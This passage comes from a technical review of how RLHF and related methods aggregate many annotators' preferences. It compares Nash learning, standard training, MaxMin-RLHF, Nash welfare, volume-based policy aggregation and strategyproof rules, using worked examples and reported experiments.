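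Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit a reward, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy when a random annotator compares a response from each. (The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash product.) If one response beats every other in a majority vote, the policy always gives that response. If majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, it chooses among the three at random. In the example with y₁, y₂ and y₃, it picks y₂ however often y₃ appears in the data. Exact duplicates don't affect it either, although Halpern and colleagues note that almost identical responses can.

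The guarantee follows from an inequality. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · u − (σ(β) − ½) · v.

Here β/4 is the slope of the choice curve at a gap of 0, where it is steepest, and σ(β) − ½ is its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1. Let u be someone's utility for a response from the Nash policy and v their utility for a response from the best policy. Since the Nash policy wins at least half the time, the left-hand side is at least 0 on average. If β is 4.6, the right-hand side is 1.15 times the Nash policy's average utility minus 0.49 times the best policy's. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1.15/0.49, or 2.34, times the Nash policy's, which matches the lower bound. The proof works for any way of sampling pairs. It also works when a penalty keeps the Nash policy close to the starting model, as long as we compare that policy only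 with others that are at least as close.

Nash learning's worst-case optimality doesn't protect the minority in the 70–30 example. Rescaled to utilities between 0 and 1, with β equal to 10, the example gives the majority 0.1 for the option and the minority 1 for the alternative. The option still wins 51.2 per cent of comparisons, so Nash learning picks it. The alternative's average utility is 0.30, which is 4.3 times the option's 0.07 and within the guarantee of 5.0.

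Brodkey and colleagues tested Nash learning on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated choice per person. Nash learning produced a higher average rating than serving the four coffees equally often, but made several groups worse off. For the worst-affected group, the best fixed mixture of coffees was on average 1.28 times as good as the mixture Nash learning produced, compared with 1.12 for equal shares. These losses are much smaller than the theoretical worst case. The researchers treated a rating of 4 from one person as equal to a 4 from another.

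### Standard training

Gölz and colleagues prove that standard training has worse guarantees. Without a limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model, it picks the Borda winner. Its distortion is then at least about β for large β, which is twice the optimum. The distortion is never more than the square of the optimal bound, and that square is 5.5 when β is 4.6. The same reasoning applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. The ranking depends on which models are paired, so Gölz and colleagues are concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

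When the policy has to stay close to the starting model, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10 and there are three responses. Nearly everyone gets a utility of 1 from c, 0.1 from a and 0 from b, but one person in 5,000 gets 1 from b and 0 from the others. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because the few people who prefer it choose it so reliably. If nearly all the comparisons are with c, b therefore gets a higher reward than a. This would not matter if the policy could switch to c, but if the starting model almost never writes c, the policy can only choose between a and b. It then moves to b, whose average utility is 1/500 of a's. Gölz and colleagues also show that if the sampling favours certain pairs, the distortion of standard training can be arbitrarily large for any β.

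Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the starting model writes. In the example, annotators mostly saw c, which the model hardly ever wrote. If the two distributions match and the developer limits extreme rewards, the distortion of standard training is at most a constant times β, so it grows no faster than that of Nash learning. With a mismatch, the loss is roughly proportional to β times the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions. Developers can therefore avoid the worst results by collecting comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train. This convincingly answers the exponential bound, but it doesn't remove the loss of about β/2 that no method can avoid.

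### Distortion when people's noise differs

All these bounds assume that β is the same for everyone. The shared β makes people's utilities comparable by converting how consistently each person chooses into an amount of utility. Assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1 isn't enough, because it doesn't require everyone's best option to be worth 1. Without a shared β, the uninformative population from the lower bound could have very different average utilities and still make the same choices.

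| Majority's noise compared with the minority's | Majority's utility for each other response | Average for a | Average for each other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.1 | **0.187** | 0.081 |
| Ten times as large | 1 | 0.187 | **0.813** |
| A tenth as large | 0.01 | **0.187** | 0.008 |

In the second row, a is the worst response instead of the best. In the third, it is 23 times as good as the others, ten times the ratio in the first row.

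Suppose the noisiest people have k times as much noise as the least noisy, and β describes the noisiest. If the minority in the construction are the noisiest people and the majority the least noisy, the lower bound becomes k times as large. In the inequality for Nash learning, kβ/4 replaces β/4 in the slopes, so its guarantee worsens by the same factor and remains the best possible. With a β of 4.6, a threefold difference in noise worsens the guarantee from 2.34 to 7.0. If k has no limit, no method can guarantee anything. A developer who wants to rely on these bounds therefore needs a limit on k, which comparisons between responses can't provide.

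## Combining rewards learned separately for each person or group

If developers record who made each choice, they can fit a separate reward function to each person or group and then decide openly how to combine them. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the benefit. Half of a population values options A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Every pair of options ties in the pooled choices, so a single reward function fitted to those choices can't show that B is a compromise. With separate reward functions, the lower of the two groups' rewards is 0.5 for B and 0 for A and C, so B is selected by maximising either the lowest reward or the product of the two rewards (the Nash product).

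Separate rewards still have arbitrary scales, and each way of combining them requires something to be comparable.

| Rule | What it needs | Whether choices supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | A common unit | Only if everyone's choices are equally noisy |
| Minimum | A common unit and a common zero | The unit on the same assumption, the zero not at all |
| Nash product | A meaningful zero for each person, but no common unit | No |

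Taking the minimum reward across people requires only level comparability when outcomes are certain. But a language model's responses are random, and comparing people's average rewards also requires a common unit.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a language model to maximise the expected reward of the worst-off group, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. To form the groups, they assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that annotator's choices most likely, train each reward model on its own annotators' choices, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. Each step of language model training then calculates every group's expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the lowest one.

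In the larger tests, GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with instructions such as to prefer answers that a schoolchild could understand or answers that only a specialist could. When one group had ten times as many annotators as the other, a single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent when the groups were equal. A language model trained with the single reward model from the unequal groups beat the starting model in 45 per cent of comparisons by the smaller group's standard. MaxMin-RLHF raised this to 60 per cent, and the larger group did no worse. With only 50 test prompts, the individual figures are rough, but the smaller group gained in all three pairs of groups tested.

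As with ensembles of reward models, the difficulty is that the zero point of each group's rewards is arbitrary. Suppose group 1's learned rewards are 2 for X and 1 for Y, and group 2's are 0 for X and 1 for Y. The lowest reward is 0 for X and 1 for Y, so max-min picks Y. Adding 5 to both of group 2's rewards changes none of the choices they predict, but the lowest reward is now 2 for X and 1 for Y, so max-min picks X. Group 1 now has the lower reward whatever the policy does, so group 2's rewards have no influence on training.

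If the policy can choose between X and Y at random, adding a constant c between 0 and 2 to group 2's rewards makes it best to give X with probability c/2, so an arbitrary number determines the compromise between the groups.

Chakraborty and colleagues include no step that fixes the zero or the unit of each group's reward. Their tests may have gone well because reward models that start from the same network and are trained the same way tend to end up with similar zeros, but nothing guarantees this. *MPO* (2025) adds that, in practice, balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

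### Where to put the zero

A developer can set each group's zero point by convention, for example by measuring its rewards relative to a reference response. The table shows the results of several conventions for the same two groups.

| Zero for each group | Group 1: X, Y | Group 2: X, Y | Max-min choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | 2, 1 | 0, 1 | Y |
| Reward of X | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | X |
| Reward of Y | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | Y |
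| Average of X and Y | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | X and Y equally often |

Measuring rewards from a reference response favours that response. The reference scores 0 for every group, so it beats any alternative that even one group likes less, which gives each group a veto over departures from it. This makes sense if the reference is a reasonable default, such as declining to take sides, but less sense if it is whatever the starting model happened to write.

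The last row is close to a convention that Wojtowicz and colleagues use. They measure each person's welfare relative to what that person would get if the system chose between two responses by tossing a coin. Chakraborty and colleagues have a usable zero in their evaluation, though not in their training. They report how often the new model beats the starting model by each group's standard, and for every group, 50 per cent means no change.

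Fixing the zero of each group's reward doesn't fix its unit. Suppose one response gives groups 1 and 2 gains of 3 and 1 over the reference, and another gives each group a gain of 2. Max-min picks the second response because its lowest gain is 2, compared with 1 for the first. But if a change of unit triples group 2's gains, the lowest gain becomes 3 for the first response and stays at 2 for the second, so max-min picks the first.

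### Independence of scales or of zeros

Zhong and colleagues place the three rules in one family,

W(v₁, …, v_M) = (average of vₘ^α)^(1/α),

where vₘ is the value of a policy to party m, which can be a person or a group. With α = 1 this is the average. As α approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies as the Nash product does, and as α falls without limit it becomes the minimum. Six standard axioms lead to this family. Within it, only the Nash rule gives the same result when one party's utilities are multiplied by a positive constant, and only the average gives the same result when a constant is added to one party's utilities. The minimum has neither property, and no rule in the family has both.

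The Bradley–Terry model fixes the unit by assumption and leaves the zero free, so the average suits choice data best. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless make Nash welfare their main example, because it stops a party from dominating merely through the scale of its rewards. They then have to supply the zero themselves. They assume that party m's reward for response y to prompt x is

Rₘ(x, y) = θₘ·φ(x, y) + C₀,

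where φ is a list of known features, θₘ is the party's weights on them, and C₀ is a constant large enough to keep all values positive. C₀ cancels out of every comparison between responses, so choices can't reveal it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a different C₀ may lead to a different policy, and that their guarantees hold only for the one they fix.

Changing C₀ can change the winner for P and Q in the earlier five-option example, where C won under the Nash product. C still wins when C₀ is 1.2, with a product of 2.89 to B's 2.86, but B wins when C₀ is 2, with 6.3 to C's 6.25.

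The constant C₀ also removes much of the Nash rule's benefit of ignoring scales. If a party's annotators became half as noisy, fitting would double θₘ but leave C₀ unchanged. This wouldn't double the party's whole reward, so the Nash rule no longer cancels the difference in noise. A separate reference outcome for each party would avoid this, because all of a party's gains over that outcome would double together. Zhong and colleagues mention this version but don't use it in their main results.

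Their guarantees concern how much welfare the chosen policy loses because the rewards come from limited data. The method finds the range of rewards that fit each party's choices and judges each policy by the least favourable rewards in those ranges. With M parties making n comparisons each, the loss is at most proportional to

√((r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, r is the number of underlying dimensions along which the parties' weights vary, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The term with d shrinks as M grows because all the parties' data help to identify the shared dimensions. The same rate holds for the average, the minimum and the Nash rule.

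The method's assumptions are demanding. Developers must know which party made each choice, the parties must answer honestly, and their choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of the assumed form. The data must also cover the kinds of responses that the best policy would give. In a simulation that met these conditions, with 24 parties, the method came closer to the best Nash welfare than separate or pooled fits did at every sample size. The simulation supports the statistical analysis, but it can't show whether real annotators meet the conditions.

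### Policies as points, and volumes as votes

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses only how each person ranks policies, so it doesn't need a zero or a unit for anyone's utility. Ordinary voting rules need a finite list of options, but there are infinitely many policies because a policy can choose actions with any probabilities. The paper therefore replaces the list with a geometric shape.

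They describe a policy by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the share of time the system spends in state s taking action a. (Later time counts for less if later rewards do.) Person i's return from the policy is the sum of d(s, a)·Rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided shape that can have many dimensions. With one state and three actions, a policy is three probabilities that add up to 1, so the polytope is a triangle with a corner for each action.

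Each person ranks the points of this shape by their return. A positive affine transformation of the person's rewards leaves this ranking unchanged.

Volume then replaces counting, so a policy's Borda score from one person is the fraction of the total volume that the person ranks below it. Suppose someone wants to avoid action 1, and a policy takes it with probability p. Policies that take action 1 more often make up a fraction (1 − p)² of the triangle's area, so if p is 1/3, this person ranks the policy above 4/9 of all policies.

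The same idea adapts several rules:

- The Borda rule picks the policy with the highest total of these shares.
- Approval voting picks the policy that the most people place in, say, their top 10 per cent.
- The max-quantile rule picks a policy that makes the lowest of these shares as high as possible.
- The proportional veto core lets any 60 per cent of people block a policy if they all prefer the same set of policies to it and that set fills more than 40 per cent of the volume, and likewise for groups of other sizes.

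Alamdari and colleagues prove that, however many people there are, some policy ranks above at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of all policies for every one of them. The proof uses the policy at the polytope's centre of gravity. Any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so the policy ranks above at least 1/e of the others whichever direction a person prefers. The triangle shows why a much better guarantee is impossible. If three people each want to avoid a different one of the three actions, any policy takes some action at least a third of the time, and the person who wants to avoid that action ranks the policy above at most 4/9 of the others. With more actions and more people, this limit falls towards 1/e.

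The central policy is chosen without regard to what people want, and a far better one may exist. The max-quantile rule searches for a better one by testing whether everyone can rank some policy above a higher and higher share of the others. Most of the computation goes into estimating volumes. Approval voting is harder to compute. Finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard when people approve only of policies in their top eighth or a smaller share, so there is probably no efficient method for large problems. It is an open question how hard the Borda rule is to compute, but a policy that everyone ranks above a share q of the others has at least q times the highest possible Borda score.

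In the experiments, a system with 243 states and 6 actions decided which of five warehouses to inspect. People cared about different warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a random factor. The table shows the geometric mean of people's returns and the Gini index, a measure of inequality where 0 means everyone does equally well.

| Rule | Gini index, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people | Gini index, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people |
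|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.202 | 0.574 | 0.439 | 0.050 |
| Leximin | 0.213 | 0.466 | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Borda | 0.103 | **0.680** | 0.023 | **0.536** |
| Max-quantile | **0.063** | 0.647 | **0.019** | **0.536** |

The rules based on volume look much fairer, but the researchers first rescaled each person's returns to run from 0 to 1, which treats the random factors as meaningless. If those factors represented how much people had at stake, the sum should depend on them, and equal rescaled returns would not mean equal benefits.

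Sampling 500,000 random policies took up to two hours with 20 parallel processes, and each rule then took under ten minutes to run. Alamdari and colleagues say that scaling beyond thousands of people, states and actions would need better algorithms. A language model has far more than thousands of possible responses.

### Is volume a convention too?

Measuring by volume treats all occupancy measures as equally likely, and Alamdari and colleagues give no argument for that choice. The rule's result therefore depends on how the designer describes the actions. Suppose there are two actions, one that Ann prefers and one that Ben prefers. The polytope is a line, and the max-quantile rule takes each action half the time, which both of them rank above half of all policies. If the designer lists Ben's action twice, as two versions that nobody can tell apart, the line becomes a triangle with most of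 its area near the side with Ben's two versions. Ann ranks a policy that takes her action with probability p above a fraction 1 − (1 − p)² of all policies, and Ben ranks it above a fraction (1 − p)². These are equal when p is about 0.29, so the rule now takes Ann's action 29 per cent of the time instead of 50, although nobody's preferences have changed.

This is Hausman's objection to counting options, applied to a new setting. It would matter a lot for language models, which can phrase some answers in far more ways than others. A designer could instead weight policies by how often some existing system would follow them, but would then have to defend the choice of system. Using volume avoids comparing Ann's unit with Ben's, but it requires deciding how much of the space each kind of behaviour fills.

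### When exaggeration pays

Annotators who know that their choices will shape a system may try to steer it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that they can benefit from doing so whether the system maximizes the sum of their rewards or the minimum. In its example for the sum, with Ann and Ben as the annotators, Ann gets 0.5 from option a and 0.75 from b, while Ben gets 0.5 from a and 0 from b. Option a wins with a total of 1 to b's 0.75. If Ann chooses as though a were worth nothing to her, a's total falls to 0.5 and b wins.

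The same lie works under max-min if b is worth 0.375 to Ben instead of 0. When Ann is honest, the lowest rewards are 0.5 for a and 0.375 for b, so a wins. When she pretends that a is worth nothing to her, a's lowest reward falls to 0 and b wins. Max-min judges each option by the reward of whoever seems worst off under it, so people can gain by understating their rewards for options they dislike.

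Annotators only choose between options, but they can still exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently. Someone who values y at 0.01 more than the alternative would choose it 50.2 per cent of the time if they answered honestly. If they choose it every time, the reward gap that best fits their choices is infinite unless the developer sets a cap or penalty. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one annotator can reduce total welfare from nearly its maximum to nearly nothing by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody. In their construction, the claim has to be about as strong as all the other annotators' preferences combined.

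A method is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible welfare. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule with three or more possible winners must be a dictatorship, where one person's favourite always wins. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth almost 1 to each. The dictator's favourite gives a total of about 1, even if the dictator is picked at random, while the shared second choice gives nearly 10.

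The paper then proposes a method that does better under extra assumptions. It fits weights on the features for each annotator and uses the median weight on each feature. If Ann's weight is already above the median, raising it changes nothing. She could move the median only by reporting a weight below it, which would move the median away from what she wants. Lying therefore gains her nothing if the system knows everyone's reported weights and can adjust each feature without affecting the others. If the weights are estimated from n choices per person, she may still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the choices cover enough of what the system might do.

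A median, however, ignores strength of preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss of welfare by treating the median as close to the average when there are many annotators, but that approximation holds only if people's weights are spread evenly around the average. In the earlier example, where an option is worth +1 to 70 per cent of people and −10 to the rest, the median is +1 and the average is −2.3, no matter how many people take part.

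Alamdari and colleagues expect their rules to be open to manipulation too. They point out that lying would be harder if the system inferred rewards from how people act, since people would have to act against their own interests in just the right way to mislead it.

### Using only the direction of preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues look for strategyproof rules for a system that repeatedly chooses between two responses. They define the system's impact as the average of α·(p − ½) over the choices it will face, where α is the difference between the two responses' features and p is the probability that the system picks the first. If a person's utility is a weighted sum of features, applying the same weights to the impact gives that person's welfare relative to choosing by coin toss. The set of possible impacts is a polytope, as is the set of occupancy measures.

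One family of strategyproof rules has everyone vote for the response they prefer in each choice. The probability of picking a response never falls when someone switches their vote to it, so voting for the response they like less can't help them. Exaggerating can't help either, because a vote doesn't record how strongly someone prefers a response. These rules also don't require people's utilities to share a unit or a zero.

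Random dictatorship, a simple member of the family, picks each response as often as a randomly drawn person would prefer it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce its effect on everyone's welfare as closely as one likes, so a developer doesn't need a separate model for each person. But the loss of welfare has no limit in the worst case. In the 70–30 example, random dictatorship picks the harmful option 70 per cent of the time. Compared with a coin toss, this lowers average welfare by 0.2 × 2.3 = 0.46, whereas always rejecting the option would raise it by 1.15.

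Ordinary pooled training has the same effect as random dictatorship when four conditions hold. Annotators must never err, each must supply the same share of the data on every choice, the choices in training must match those the model faces in use, and the model must pick responses with the probabilities it has learned. When annotators are noisy, they can again gain by exaggerating. Someone who would honestly pick y 60 per cent of the time can give y their whole vote, instead of 60 per cent of it, by picking it every time.

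Wojtowicz and colleagues tested these rules on people's real choices about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, trolley problems and language model responses, fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in strength. In the other two datasets, they often disagreed on direction as well. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare in all four datasets, because none resembled the worst case, in which a few people feel very strongly and the majority hardly care. Nobody in these datasets had a reason to lie, so the results can be used to estimate the welfare lost by guarding against manipulation, but not how much manipulation there would be. The welfare totals also depend on the assumption that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

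In the language model data, which came from 2,387 annotators, some people did worse than with a coin toss under each of three methods (maximising the sum, pooled training and random dictatorship). Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore also maximised the sum subject to a floor on each person's welfare, which works like giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. This removed the worst harms but lowered average welfare, and most of that drop was due to a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with those of the rest. A floor at the level of a coin toss needs no common unit, because it depends only on whether each person gains or loses, but maximising the sum still requires one.
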